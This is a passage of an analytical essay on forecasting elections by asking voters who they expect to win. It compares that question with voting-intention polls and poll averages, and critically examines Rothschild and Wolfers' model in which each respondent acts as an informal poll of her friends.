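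The national forecast was wrong for a different reason. When respondents are almost evenly split, the predicted winner depends on the equation used. Murr and Lewis-Beck's equation gives the Democrat 39.3 percent of the vote plus 0.2 for each percentage point of respondents expecting a Democratic win, so a Democrat needs about 54 percent of respondents to be forecast ahead. In 2020, 51.3 percent expected Biden to win, which put his forecast at 49.6 percent. Graefe's equation puts the same handicap on the party in the White House, which in 2020 was Trump's. In an Economist/YouGov poll that July, 40 percent expected Trump to win and 39 percent expected Biden to. The updated version of Graefe's equation, whose data include the 2020 result, converts those answers to about 50.5 percent for Biden, who got 52.3.

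People in a better sample gave more sensible answers about their states in the same election. For *What to expect when you're electing* (2023), Huber and Tucker had YouGov ask 1,000 people shortly before the vote how likely Trump or Biden was to win their state, the popular vote and the Electoral College. They put the answers on a scale from 0 (Trump extremely likely) to 1 (Biden extremely likely). When rating their own state, people in states Biden won averaged 0.38 higher than people in states Trump won, and the gap was about as large among Republicans as among Democrats. In the seven safest Trump states, everyone who named a likely winner named Trump.

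But forecasters don't need a poll to call the safest states. In the battlegrounds, a third of respondents rated the two candidates equally likely to win, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. The average answer was near 0.5 both in the close states that Biden won and in those that Trump won. Respondents knew these states were close but couldn't tell who would win them.

Thompson-Collart and colleagues were one of two groups that published forecasts from winner questions before the 2024 vote. The polling firm Léger interviewed 1,607 Americans for them between 13 May and 2 July, when Biden was still the Democratic candidate. Respondents gave each candidate a probability of winning, and the researchers divided each candidate's average by the total to get a vote share. This gave Trump 55 percent nationally and the lead in all seven states they examined. They argue that Biden's withdrawal three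 weeks later makes it unfair to score the forecast, which seems right. But the method is also flawed, because it treats a chance of winning as a share of the vote. With medians instead of averages, it forecast that Trump would get 80 percent of the vote in North Carolina, where he got about 51 percent.

The other forecast covered the candidates who actually ran. *Your 'Citizen Forecast' calls the presidential race for* (2024), published by NPR Illinois, describes a University of Illinois Springfield survey that asked 2,000 people between 25 September and 3 October to predict the Electoral College totals directly. The question had two versions, one with a reminder of the 2020 result, and the median respondent gave Kamala Harris 272 votes in one and 292 in the other. Awarding each state according to its own respondents' expectations gave Harris 305 votes, including those of Arkansas. Trump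 won with 312.

Seven well-known forecasting models, which the researchers listed for comparison, did no better that week, giving Harris between 273 and 287 electoral votes. Silver Bulletin's *So, how did the polls do in 2024?* reports that only 63 percent of presidential intention polls had the eventual winner ahead, the lowest figure since 1998, though many were off by just a point or two. Two years earlier, in a race for governor of Illinois that was never in much doubt, the Springfield team's winner question came closer than the polls to J. B. Pritzker's margin.

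Graefe noted a few weeks before the 2014 midterms that Gallup's respondents expected the Republicans to win both chambers of Congress, and the Republicans did. Early answers about the elections of 3 November 2026 were wrong. In April 2025, the most common prediction for each chamber in a poll of 1,000 people was a slim Republican majority, according to Verasight's *In April 2025, Republicans were favored to win the House and Senate*. In February 2026, 44 percent of registered voters still expected the Republicans to win the House, while 40 percent expected the Democrats to win it (Napolitan News Service, 2026).

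Intention polls, by contrast, favored the Democrats throughout. The German Marshall Fund's *The US Midterm Elections Enter the Homestretch* notes that the Democrats had led for 17 months on the generic ballot, which asks people which party's candidate they will support for the House. In July, Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) put that lead at 43% to 37% among registered voters.

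Most Americans eventually expected the Democrats to win the House. In a Pew survey of 5,062 adults that ended on 4 October, 55 percent expected this and 40 percent expected the Republicans to win (*Most Americans expect Democrats to win House, Pew survey finds*, 2026). On the Senate, 48 percent expected the Republicans to keep control and 46 percent expected the Democrats to take it. The morning after the election, ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) projected that the Democrats had gained the Senate, with 54 seats to 44 and two undecided. Weighting the same page's exit poll results by sex implies that Democratic candidates led the national House vote by about 54 to 44, a margin that normally brings a comfortable majority.

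In 2026, intention polls were the better long-range guide to the House, pointing to the eventual winner many months before the winner question did. This time their advantage did not depend on Australia. A month before the vote, the winner question also narrowly favored the wrong party for the Senate, which turned out not to be close. The Senate is hard to ask the public about because someone who feels the national mood has shifted still has to work out which seats are up and how many would have to change hands.

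### Against averages of many polls

The best-known figures supporting the winner question come from the 217 surveys behind Graefe's equation. In 193 of them (89 percent), most respondents correctly predicted the winner. Over the last 100 days of the seven campaigns from 1988 to 2012, Graefe's vote-share forecasts from winner questions had 51 percent less error than intention polls published the same day.

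This comparison is with individual polls, and sampling error alone makes a poll of 1,000 people miss by about 1.3 points on average. Averaging 20 such polls reduces that to 0.3. People who follow elections today usually look at averages, which have already removed much of the noise that the winner question has been credited with reducing. The flat slope of Graefe's equation also made the winner forecasts steadier, while the polls had no similar adjustment. In the state data, shrinking both the winner forecasts and the polls halved the winner question's relative advantage, and it may have a similar effect here.

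Comparing the winner question with prediction markets better shows how it does against well-processed information, because traders can look at every poll before betting on the result. PollyVote's *Citizen forecasts* reports that the question's error was 6 percent lower than the markets', a difference that could easily be luck over seven elections.

Averages of voting-intention polls have a strong record in states with enough polls to average. Galesic and colleagues found that even in 2016, a notoriously bad year for polls, averages of some 60 polls per state were right about the winner in 90 percent of states. The ANES winner question was right in 81 percent over its ten elections. The comparison is uneven, because the ANES had 38 respondents per state and the averages had tens of thousands. Still, the question's success with small samples is no reason to prefer it where plenty of state polls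 exist.

The national evidence is more favorable. *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election* reports that over the last 100 days of the five campaigns from 2004 to 2020, forecasts from winner questions missed the popular vote by 1.2 points on average. That made them more accurate than any other component of PollyVote's forecast, including poll averages. Predicting a tie every time would also have done reasonably well, because all five elections were fairly close, but its average error would have been larger, at 2.1 points.

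Polling errors were also larger than typical in two of the five elections, 2016 and 2020, according to AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), a review by the American pollsters' professional association. Averaging can't remove an error that most polls share, so a different kind of question could improve forecasts most in those years.

On 8 October 2024, four weeks before the presidential election, Graefe recorded forecasts of Harris's share of the two-party vote from several sources. The average of eight poll aggregators was 51.5 percent, compared with 52.0 from experts, 52.2 from betting markets and similar sources, and 49.5 from winner questions. Graefe thought Trump was unlikely to win the popular vote, but suggested that the winner answers might be a sign that the polls were overstating Harris's support. Harris finished with 49.19 percent, according to East Carolina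 University's *Dr. Lockerbie’s 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*. The winner forecast missed by 0.3 points and the poll average by 2.3.

This is the strongest single result for the winner question against averages of many large polls, because Graefe published the forecast before the election and used a method fixed years earlier. But it is only one election, and the forecast's accuracy came only partly from the respondents' answers. Solving Graefe's equation backward from 49.5 percent gives about 51 percent of respondents expecting Harris to win, slightly more than expected Trump to win, much as in the Springfield survey. The equation still predicted a narrow defeat for her because it puts the party in the White House at a disadvantage.

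## One answer as a poll of ten or twenty friends

The winner question most clearly outperforms the intention question in small samples, such as the ANES's state samples, which average 38 people. Rothschild and Wolfers explain this with a model in which each respondent has already taken a small poll of herself and some of her friends, family and coworkers. When asked who will win, she names the candidate who leads in that poll, so her answer reflects several people's votes, while her answer to the intention question gives only her own.

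### From friends to a forecast

Suppose the Democrat will get a share *v* of a state's vote, and a respondent knows how *m* likely voters, including herself, plan to vote. The simplest version of the model assumes that these *m* people are a random sample of the state's voters, so her knowledge is equivalent to a poll of *m* people. The Democratic share in such a poll averages *v*, with a variance of *v*(1 − *v*)/*m*. In a close race *v*(1 − *v*) is nearly ¼, so the variance is about 1/(4*m*) and the standard deviation about 1/(2√*m*).

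She names the Democrat if more than half of her poll is Democratic. With a bell curve for the sampling error, the chance of that is

Φ(2√*m* × (*v* − 0.5)).

This is the curve that converts winner answers into vote shares, with 1/(2√*m*) in place of *s*, the typical error in a respondent's impression of the race. Setting the two equal gives

*m* = 1/(4*s*²).

With *s* at 0.15, *m* is 1/0.09, or about 11. The standard error is 1.12, so the 95 percent range is roughly 9 to 13. Respondents in the state data therefore answered as if each had polled herself and ten friends.

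Nobody counted any friends to get this number. Rothschild and Wolfers inferred it from how much respondents disagree. If everyone had polled thousands of people, nearly all of them would name the same winner even in a close race. If everyone had asked only a couple of friends, luck would decide many of the answers and opinion would be split. The formula gives these percentages of respondents who name the leader:

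| People in each informal poll | Leader heading for 52 percent | Leader heading for 55 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (only herself) | 52 | 55 |
| 11 | 55 | 63 |
| 100 | 66 | 84 |
| 1,000 | 90 | more than 99 |

When the Democrat is heading for 52 percent and *m* is 11, 2√11 × 0.02 is 0.133, and 55.3 percent of respondents name the Democrat. That is only 3.3 points more than the share who intend to vote for her. But the share naming her is 5.3 points above one half instead of 2, while the sampling error in a group of 38 is still about 8 points. The majority of the 38 will therefore name the right winner about 74 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for a majority of their own votes. In the real state data, the winner question was right in a higher 81 percent of races because most states aren't as close as 52 to 48.

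### Eleven friends or twenty

Real friends are not a random sample of the state. People tend to have friends who vote as they do, a pattern called homophily, so most circles lean one way. Rothschild and Wolfers consider two cases.

In the first, the respondent knows how her circle leans and corrects for it. If her friends usually vote 10 points more Democratic than the state, and 62 percent of them now plan to vote Democratic, she subtracts 10 and gets 52. The subtraction adds no error, so her estimate is about as accurate as one from a random sample of the same size, and *m* is still 11.

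In the second case something has moved her whole circle this year, and she doesn't know it. Perhaps a local factory has closed and all her friends blame the president. Her informal poll now has two sources of error: the luck of which friends she has, with variance 1/(4*m*), and the movement they share. If the shared part accounts for a fraction η of the total, the total variance is 1/(4*m*(1 − η)). The match with *s* then gives

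*m*(1 − η) ≈ 11.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so the answers to the winner question can't determine either one. Eleven independent friends fit the data exactly as well as 15 friends with η at a quarter, 22 with η at a half or 111 with η at nine-tenths. All of these combinations produce the same curve and forecasts, so Rothschild and Wolfers call them "observationally equivalent". The effective sample size, which is the number of independent random voters whose answers would carry the same information, is 11 in every case.

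To choose among them, Rothschild and Wolfers needed outside evidence about friends. After the 2000 election, the ANES asked people to name up to four others with whom they discussed politics and to say how each had voted. Rothschild and Wolfers split the variation in these votes within each state into a part common to a circle and a part particular to each person. *Forecasting* (Rothschild, 2011), a set of slides, gives variances of 0.110 for the circle and 0.137 for the individual, so the circle's share is 0.110/0.247, a little under 45 percent. Taking this as η gives *m* = 11.1/0.555, or 20. Accordingly, voters answer as if they had polled ten friends in the abstract of a July 2011 draft by Rothschild and Wolfers and twenty in the abstract from November 2012, although the respondents' answers were the same in both.

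The figure of twenty doesn't hold up, because η in the formula is the shared part of the variance of a circle's average, while η in the survey is the shared part of the variance of a single person's vote. Averaging over 20 friends cuts the individual part from 0.137 to about 0.007 but leaves the shared part at 0.110, so about 94 percent of the average's variance is shared. The shared part alone is also about five times the total variance consistent with the winner answers (0.15², or 0.0225). A respondent who took such a circle at face value would know about as much as someone who had asked two random voters, however many friends she had. A formula for correlated friends in Rothschild's slides has the same limit.

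Even a person's wider circle is far from a random sample, though it may be more mixed than the people they talk politics with, often a spouse or a close relative. Palermo and colleagues used the two 2016 polls that asked about all of a respondent's contacts and estimated that, on average, about 24 percent of those contacts backed the other candidate. In a tied race, a typical Democrat's circle would then be 76 percent Democratic and a typical Republican's 24 percent. Each would be off by 26 points in one direction or the other, which gives a variance of 0.068, still three times too large.

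So if people reason from their friends at all, they must correct heavily for how those friends lean, as in the first of the two cases. Their answers suggest that they do. If respondents with circles like those of 2016 simply counted their own vote and those of ten friends, about 98 percent would expect their own candidate to win. In the ANES state data, 71 percent did. Circles were probably more mixed in earlier decades, but they would have to have been nearly random for simple counting to produce 71 percent.

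The correction isn't complete, though. Indridason, a political scientist, argues that voters judge a party's support from their social networks and that voters in echo chambers overestimate an underdog's chances. In Indridason's voting experiments, some groups got signals from a simulated network, and underdogs had more support when the network was like-minded than when it was random. *What Do Your Friends Think?* (2018) analyzes polling through friends mathematically and finds that the estimate is also biased if people with many friends tend to prefer one candidate.

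The figure of eleven is still a valid summary of how accurate respondents are, but the story of ten randomly chosen friends has to be dropped. The figure of twenty was an attempt to make that story more realistic, and there is no good reason to prefer it to eleven.

### What one answer is worth to a pollster

The Star-Advertiser's article on the research, *A better poll question*, reported that a typical voter has as much information as about ten randomly chosen voters, and that expectations questions could effectively increase a survey's sample. In the abstract of their March 2011 draft, Rothschild and Wolfers also equate every response with a poll of several people. These comparisons don't necessarily mean that 100 answers about who will win are as good as 1,100 answers about how people will vote.

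They aren't, even if the model is exactly right, because the respondent gives only one name, not the results of her informal poll. The pollster can't tell a respondent whose poll came out 6 to 5 from one whose poll came out 11 to 0.

Rothschild and Wolfers don't calculate the size of this loss, but it follows from their model in a few steps, starting with a race near 50–50 and *N* independent respondents.

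1. With an intention question, the estimate of *v* has a variance of 1/(4*N*).
2. With a winner question, the share *x* who name the Democrat also has a variance of 1/(4*N*), since it too is a proportion near one half.
3. But *x* moves faster than *v*. The height of the bell curve at its centre is 1/√(2π), so a one-point rise in *v* raises *x* by 2√*m*/√(2π) points. For *m* = 11 that is about 2.7 points.
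4. Converting *x* back into *v* therefore divides the error by 2.7 and the variance by its square, which is 2*m*/π.

One winner answer is therefore worth (2/π) × *m*, or about 0.64*m*, intention answers. With an effective sample size of 11, that is about seven intention answers. An exact calculation for eleven votes, without the bell-curve approximation, gives 7.3.

The earlier example is consistent with this. Thirty-eight winner answers at seven each are worth about 270 intention answers, and a random intention poll of 270 people would show a candidate with 52 percent support ahead 74 percent of the time. If each answer were worth the full eleven, the figure would be 79 percent. A winner answer is also worth fewer intention answers in a more lopsided race, because more respondents agree and their answers provide less information about the margin. At 60–40, it is worth about six.

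A pollster could try to recover the lost third with a social-circle question, which asks for the result of the informal poll instead of the leader. In work on what he calls social sampling, Anirban Dasgupta finds that when people summarize their friends' answers, a poll needs a smaller sample, by a factor of roughly the average number of friends. But the poll also takes on any systematic bias in the network.

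### Why the gain stops growing

The seven-to-one figure also depends on respondents making independent errors, so that one person overestimating the Democrat doesn't make the next more likely to overestimate them too. But people in the same town have friends in common and read the same local news, and a late swing pushes everyone's predictions off in the same direction.

In their March 2011 draft, Rothschild and Wolfers estimate how strongly the errors go together from how slowly forecasts improve as the state samples grow. The correlation between two respondents in the same sample is 0.045 for winner answers and 0.030 for intentions. These look negligible, but in a sample of *n* people a correlation of ρ reduces the effective number of answers to

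*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

which can never exceed 1/ρ. For winner answers the ceiling is 22 independent answers, and for intentions it is 33. The 38 people in an average state sample count as 14 for the winner question and 18 for the intention question.

The table applies this to the same 52–48 race and shows the percentage of the time the majority answer is right, first with independent errors and then with the estimated correlations. The intention columns leave out late swings.

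| Respondents | Intention, independent | Winner, independent | Intention, correlated | Winner, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 60 | 74 | 57 | 66 |
| 200 | 71 | 93 | 58 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 90 | more than 99 | 59 | 69 |

With the ANES correlations, going from 200 respondents to 1,000 hardly improves the accuracy of either question. The winner question stays about 10 points ahead but is still far from certain to be right.

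A poll that samples at random from the whole state avoids the ANES's clustering, so the first column is the better guide to an ordinary intention poll. It is less clear which column suits the winner question, because random sampling doesn't reduce mistakes that come from news everyone has seen. If the full 0.045 remained, a random intention poll of 1,000 people would be right 90 percent of the time, and a winner poll of any size would be right at most 69 percent of the time.

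Even a much smaller correlation among winner answers, about 0.006, would erase the seven-to-one advantage at 1,000 respondents. Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that little of what respondents know is common information, meaning polls, news and whatever else they have all seen. But that share must be extremely small for the model's gain to hold at the sample sizes pollsters actually use. The archived polls, which mostly had about 1,000 respondents, are consistent with shared errors removing much of the gain. In the last 90 days before an election, the winner question had no overall lead in races other than those in Australia and American presidential contests.

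### Honest reports and equal knowledge

The model also requires that the respondent's friends tell her how they will vote, or at least let it show, and that she know which of them will turn out.

A respondent may report her friends' turnout more accurately than they would themselves. According to Leeds University Business School's *Can asking about people's social circles inform election predictions?*, people are reluctant to admit that they won't vote, but have no need to embellish when they describe their friends. She may also be more accurate about a friend's embarrassing choice of candidate, as long as he was open about it with her. If he hid it from everyone, she will give the same wrong answer he would have given a pollster.

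The respondent may also fill in gaps with her own opinion. The 2000 survey asked respondents how they thought their discussion partners had voted, and nobody checked with the partners. People who assume that their friends agree with them make circles look more alike than they are, so the circle's 45 percent share of the variation could be too high. A lower share would make the figure of twenty slightly more plausible, but hardly enough to support it. The same assumption would also mean that the informal polls include votes the respondent made up.

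The least believable premise is that all respondents have equal knowledge, meaning the same *m*. The few data on how many friends people have in mind suggest a wide spread. For a pilot survey with Gallup, described in the 2011 slides, Rothschild and Wolfers asked 81 people in four early-voting states to think of the friends, relatives and coworkers with whom they regularly discussed politics and who were likely to vote in the Republican presidential primary. Respondents then said how many of these people supported each candidate. The average respondent reported on 21 people, but the median was 10, so a few respondents with very large circles pulled the average up. These two numbers can't be equated with the model's ten and twenty, because they are counts of like-minded friends and the model's eleven is a count of independent strangers.

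If some respondents know more than others, the figure of eleven people may not describe any of them. Suppose half of the respondents know only their own vote and so name their own candidate. Their winner answers then match their intention answers, and each is worth exactly one intention answer. In a close race, a one-point rise in *v* would raise the share of this half who name the Democrat by one point. In the data, the average rise across all respondents is about 2.7 points, so the rise in the other half would have to be about 4.3 points, which would require each of them to have informally polled about 29 people. An answer from this informed half would be worth about 19 intention answers. A pollster who could tell the two halves apart and weight them accordingly would get the equivalent of about ten intention answers per respondent instead of seven.

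Circle size is one possible way to tell them apart. In *Social networks and citizen election forecasting: The more friends the better*, Leiter, Murr and colleagues (2018) used a German survey that measured respondents' social networks directly, whereas earlier studies had relied on indirect signs. They argue that these networks are a big part of why most citizens forecast elections correctly.

Respondents' knowledge also varies between elections. Applying *m* = 1/(4*s*²) to the national ANES answers gives an effective sample size of about 180 for 1996 and about 30 for 2008. Figures from a single election are rough because they mix individual errors with errors that all respondents shared. Still, hardly anyone discusses an election with 180 people, so much of what respondents knew about the 1996 race must have come from sources other than their friends.

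## Friends, news or wishes: where the information comes from

A respondent can draw on what she knows of her friends' votes and on public information such as news reports and polls. Her hopes may also affect her answer.

Where the information comes from determines how much a larger sample helps. Leiter and colleagues give an example in which each respondent has a 60 percent chance of naming the right winner. If nine respondents reach their answers independently, the majority is right 73 percent of the time. If all nine take their answer from the same newspaper, the majority is right 60 percent of the time, and the same would be true of nine thousand. Hopes push the predictions of Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, so their effects largely cancel out in a balanced sample but not in a lopsided one.

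Just the Social Facts (2014), a blog about survey data, quotes a column in which Justin Wolfers says voters' information comes from the voting intentions of friends and neighbours, yard signs, bumper stickers and a sense of momentum. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Justin Wolfers speaks with New York Times about polling voter expectation* adds news coverage. How much each source contributes is disputed.

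### Measuring disagreement

Rothschild and Wolfers estimate the common share from how much respondents disagree. Suppose a state is heading for a 55–45 Democratic win and each respondent's impression of the race has a typical error of 15 points, as in the ANES state data. If the errors are independent, about 63 percent of respondents will name the Democrat in every such state. If everyone has the same information and reads it the same way, respondents will all name the Democrat in about 63 percent of such states and all name the Republican in the rest. Respondents are right equally often in both cases, but they disagree only in the first.

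Rothschild and Wolfers simulated elections in which common information accounted for all, 86 percent, half, 14 percent or none of the variation in respondents' impressions. The real answers closely resembled the 14 percent simulation. They then estimated the share by adding a term to their probit regression that shifts all the respondents in a race together, and again got about 14 percent, with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. They conclude that the vast majority of the information is private, such as what people learn from an informal poll of friends. Allowing for the common part reduces the effective sample size only slightly, from eleven people to nine or ten.

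A 14 percent share is small for an individual respondent, but it matters a great deal to a pollster because interviewing more people does not reduce it. A respondent's error has a standard deviation of 15 points of vote share, so the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.15 × √0.14, or 5.6 points. In nearly a fifth of the states heading for 55–45, that would be enough to make most of the population name the loser. Even with an unlimited sample, the winner question would be only about as precise as a random intention poll of 80 people. The correlation between answers in the March 2011 draft implies a shared error of about 4 points. Part of either figure comes from the clustering of ANES interviews.

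The test also assumes that people who receive the same news take the same message from it. In practice, some voters read the whole article, some remember only half the headline, and some confuse one state with another. Their mistakes differ, so the regression counts them as private information even if these voters have never discussed politics with a friend. The test can therefore reject the idea that everyone reads the same news in the same way, but it can't show that the other 86 percent came from friends.

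The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. The model assumes that respondents weight each source by its accuracy. A common share of 14 percent then implies that someone who relied on common information alone would typically be wrong about a state's vote by 40 points. But common information includes past election results, and a forecaster who put every state at the historical average would have missed by only about 9 points. Either respondents hardly used public information or they got it wrong, and the model allows for neither.

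### Do respondents repeat the news?

Azari and Gelman (2017), in *19 Things We Learned from the 2016 Election*, argue that respondents asked who will win do little more than process what they have seen in the media. Gelman had been sceptical of the question since 2012, and he and Azari remained so after the 2016 result surprised most people. In *Polling by asking people about their neighbors*, Gelman writes that the question invites people "to spit back what they've already seen in the news media".

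The 2016 election fits this objection, since both the news and the average respondent had Clinton as the favourite. But friends could have misled people too, because Clinton won the popular vote and even a perfect informal poll of the country would have led respondents to name her.

The election of 1948 is a better test because experts almost unanimously expected Thomas Dewey to beat Harry Truman, while voters were more evenly divided. Just the Social Facts found a late September Gallup poll in which 56 percent expected Dewey to carry their state and 25 percent expected Truman to. In the same poll, 46 percent intended to vote for Dewey and 40 percent for Truman, which gave Dewey about 53.5 percent of the two-candidate vote. If each respondent had judged the race from an informal poll of eleven people, about 59 percent of those naming either man should have named Dewey, but 69 percent did.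 The expert consensus is the most likely source of the extra ten points. Truman won, and only 19 percent of people said afterwards that they had expected him to.

The 1948 error is consistent with Rothschild and Wolfers's estimate of the common share from the ANES. To get from 59 to 69 percent, respondents' impressions needed to be only about 4 points too favourable to Dewey, which is less than the typical shared error of 5.6 points. But 1948 does show that a shared error can be large enough to make the winner question worse than the intention question.

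The 2022 midterms are harder to interpret. The Marist College poll asked who would win and how respondents' friends, family and coworkers would vote. Voting intentions were about even, but among registered voters the Republicans led by 10 points on the winner question and by 12 on the friends question. These results are consistent with two explanations. Respondents may have expected a Republican win because most of their friends seemed to be voting Republican, as the informal-poll model assumes. Or talk of a strong Republican year could have affected both answers, since someone who isn't sure how a coworker votes has to guess.

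Respondents don't always follow the polls, however. In February 2026 more registered voters expected the Republicans to win the House than expected the Democrats to, although the Democrats had led in intention polls for months. Those who expected a Republican win may have been relying on older common information, the Republicans' win in the last House election.

Friends and news are also hard to separate because friends pass on the news. If a voter's brother tells her that Dewey can't lose, he may only be repeating what he heard on the radio. *Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (Krishnamurthy and Hoiles, 2015) describes a related problem called data incest. In its example, a diner rates a restaurant highly, a second diner goes there because of that rating and also rates it highly, and the first diner takes the second rating as independent confirmation. The same thing can happen when friends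 trade predictions about an election. People become overconfident, and estimates from a poll of their beliefs can be strongly biased. An informal poll avoids some of this if friends report their own votes, but in real conversations people mix their votes with their predictions.

### Old data and new polls

The estimate of the common share comes from nine election years between 1952 and 2004. Few voters in 1952 or 1976 could have looked up a poll of their own state, but in 2016 there were about 60 polls per state. The share should therefore be higher now, and some evidence suggests it is. Under the curve fitted to the older data, about one respondent in six should name the loser in a state that splits 65–35. In Huber and Tucker's 2020 survey, everyone in the seven safest Trump states who named a likely winner named Trump. The samples in those states were small. People there may have relied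 more on past results than on polls, but both are common information.

Even so, people disagree about election outcomes when polls are plentiful. Delavande and Manski (2011), in *Candidate Preferences and Expectations of Election Outcomes*, found large differences in what members of the American Life Panel, a survey that follows the same people over time, expected in the 2008 presidential election and in several statewide elections in 2010. Their expectations would have differed little if everyone had absorbed the same published averages. But the differences don't show that expectations come from friends, since people can also disagree because they ignore or distrust the polls.

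The estimate of 0.14 is probably too low for a presidential race today, especially a national one. Researchers could apply Rothschild and Wolfers's method to the ANES surveys since 2004, and a new estimate would be more useful than further argument over the old one.

### A survey that counted friends

If friends are an important source, people who talk to more of them should forecast better. Leiter and colleagues tested this with interviews from October and November 1990, before the first federal election of reunified Germany. Respondents named up to five people with whom they discussed important matters, and said how often they talked politics with each, how much each knew and which party each supported. They also said whether they expected the CDU, which won, or the SPD to lead the next government. The main analysis covers 1,547 people who named at least one discussion partner. About a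 quarter of the West Germans and 18 percent of the East Germans gave the wrong party or didn't know.

The researchers compared people who were alike in age, education, political interest, voting intention and attention to the news. Someone with five discussion partners was 15 points more likely to name the CDU than someone with one. Someone whose partners all supported left-leaning parties was 16 points less likely to do so than someone with no such partners. Frequent political discussion also helped, although the evidence was weaker. Having knowledgeable or politically mixed partners made no clear difference, and neither did attention to television or newspaper news.

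The last result is the best direct evidence against the view that respondents merely repeat the news. It isn't conclusive, because political interest was one of the strongest predictors, and interested people pick up news in ways that a question about television may miss. The polls had also shown the CDU ahead since August, so anyone following the news would have answered correctly, and friends could have helped by passing the news on.

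The pattern of wrong answers supports this reading. Compared with people with one partner, those with five were 11 points less likely to answer "don't know" but only 2 points less likely to name the SPD. Having more friends mainly made people willing to give an answer. If friends worked as a sample of voters, people with more friends should also have given fewer wrong answers. However, only about one respondent in ten named the SPD, which left little room for improvement.

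The effect of left-leaning partners is more informative, because news coverage doesn't explain it. People with such partners could see the same polls as everyone else but expected a CDU win less often. They evidently used what they knew of their friends' votes without fully correcting for how unrepresentative those friends were.

Asking about friends gave forecasters very little help in predicting which respondents would be right. Leiter and colleagues measured how well different questions did this, using a score on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best combination of questions scored 61.4 without the number of discussion partners and 62.6 with it. Age helped more, as did knowing whether the respondent expected her own party to win, which relates to the third source, wishes.

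### Hopes

In the ANES state data, 70.9 percent of respondents expected the candidate they intended to vote for to win their state. Among those intending to vote Democratic, 68.8 percent expected a Democratic win, compared with 27.0 percent of those intending to vote Republican. The correlation between intention and expectation was 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 means everyone expected their own candidate to win.

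As early as 1936, Hayes reported that most people intending to vote for Herbert Hoover in 1932 had expected him to win, although he lost in a landslide. Donald Granberg and Edward Brent found a strong link between preference and expectation in the elections from 1952 to 1980 and treated it as wishful thinking, in which people adjust their expectations to fit what they want. Zlatan Krizan and colleagues, who studied the 2008 election, call the link "one of the most robust findings in social psychology".

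A bandwagon effect, in which people come to prefer the candidate they expect to win, would produce the same correlation with the causation reversed. It would also make the winner question look like a better forecast, because expectations would cause some of the votes they predict. A survey that asks both questions only once can't separate the two effects. The 1948 election shows that any bandwagon effect can be too weak to decide the outcome, since far more people expected Dewey to win than Truman, and Truman won.

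Rothschild and Wolfers argue that much of the correlation needs neither explanation. They disagree with Granberg and the political scientist Sören Holmberg, who wrote that rational voters' expectations would have no systematic relation to their preferences. But a voter's own preference is evidence about the electorate, and it carries considerable weight in a small informal poll. In a tied race, a Democrat who polls herself and ten randomly chosen friends needs six Democratic votes out of eleven to expect a Democratic win. Her own vote is one of them, so she needs at least five from her friends. The chance of that is 62 percent, the same as the chance of at least five heads in ten coin tosses. Rothschild and Wolfers get 62.6 percent with a bell-curve approximation.

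A Republican in the same position expects the Democrat to win 37.4 percent of the time. The gap between the two voters is 25 points, and when the answers to both questions split evenly, the gap equals the correlation. The simple model therefore produces a correlation of 0.25 without any wishful thinking.

In the full version of the model, friends' votes are correlated and there is some common information. The respondent's own vote then counts for less, because it is one vote in a larger informal poll. In a tied race, this version predicts that 57.6 percent of voters expect their own candidate to win, which is a correlation of 0.15 between vote and expectation. Rothschild and Wolfers write that the model explains about half of the observed gap between the parties' voters. By their figures for a tied race, the simple version explains about 60 percent and the full version a little over a third.

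The full version of the model isn't necessarily more realistic. It relies heavily on the 45 percent estimate of how alike friends are, which isn't reliable enough for that. It also treats a respondent's own vote as unrelated to her friends' votes, even though it assumes that friends tend to vote alike. If the model included that link, an uncorrected informal poll would favor her own candidate much more often than 57.6 percent of the time.

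This leaves two explanations for the part of the correlation that the simple model misses. People may believe what they want to believe, or they may correct too little for having like-minded friends. Hayes wrote in 1936 that the pattern could be real wishful thinking or "over-subjection to a strictly limited mass of data". The German survey has evidence for both. The politics of respondents' friends affected their forecasts even among people with the same voting intention, which fits the second explanation. But CDU voters had about eight times the odds of naming the CDU that small-party voters had, even when their friends' politics were alike, so something about their own preference mattered too. SPD voters, however, were no more likely to be wrong than small-party voters. According to Leiter and colleagues, *More than wishful thinking* (Meffert, Huber and colleagues, 2011) also found that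 German voters could form reasonable expectations about which party would win.

The excess is fairly modest, whatever causes it. If a little over a fifth of respondents simply named their own candidate and everyone else behaved as in the simple model, about 71 percent would expect their own side to win a close race, as in the real data. The political scientists Carole Uhlaner and Bernard Grofman model how voters gather information, including the extreme case in which people accept only information that fits their own voting intention. People's forecasts are then exactly as informative as their intentions. Even with total wishful thinking, the winner question would therefore be no worse than the intention question, as long as the sample was the same.

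### Polling only one party's voters

The strongest evidence that voters' hopes don't outweigh their information comes from samples containing only one party's supporters. Rothschild and Wolfers removed everyone who intended to vote Republican from the ANES state samples, then repeated the analysis with the Democrats removed instead. This cut the average sample from 38 people to about 19. An intention question would be useless in such a sample because every answer would be the same. The table compares forecasts from these respondents' expectations with forecasts from the full sample's voting intentions in the same races. All the forecasts include shrinkage, and the errors are in points of the two-party vote.

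| Whose expectations | Root mean squared error, expectations | Root mean squared error, everyone's intentions | Races in which expectations were closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic voters only | 7.0 | 7.5 | 53% |
| Republican voters only | 6.2 | 7.1 | 56% |
| Everyone | 6.0 | 7.6 | 63% |

The expectations of respondents from one party, half the sample, gave a better forecast than the voting intentions of the whole sample. The advantage is clear for Republicans but only weakly significant for Democrats. Republicans' expectations were nearly as accurate as those of the whole sample.

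This works because the forecaster can subtract a constant amount of optimism. On average, the share of Democratic voters who expected a Democratic win was 20 points higher than the estimated share in the whole population, and among Republican voters it was 11 points lower. After that correction, the forecast depends on how the answers differ from state to state. Democrats in a state their party is about to lose badly are still more hopeful than their neighbours, but less hopeful than Democrats in a close state. If they had answered purely from hope, they would all have named the Democrat in every state, and the forecasts would have been no better than the historical average.

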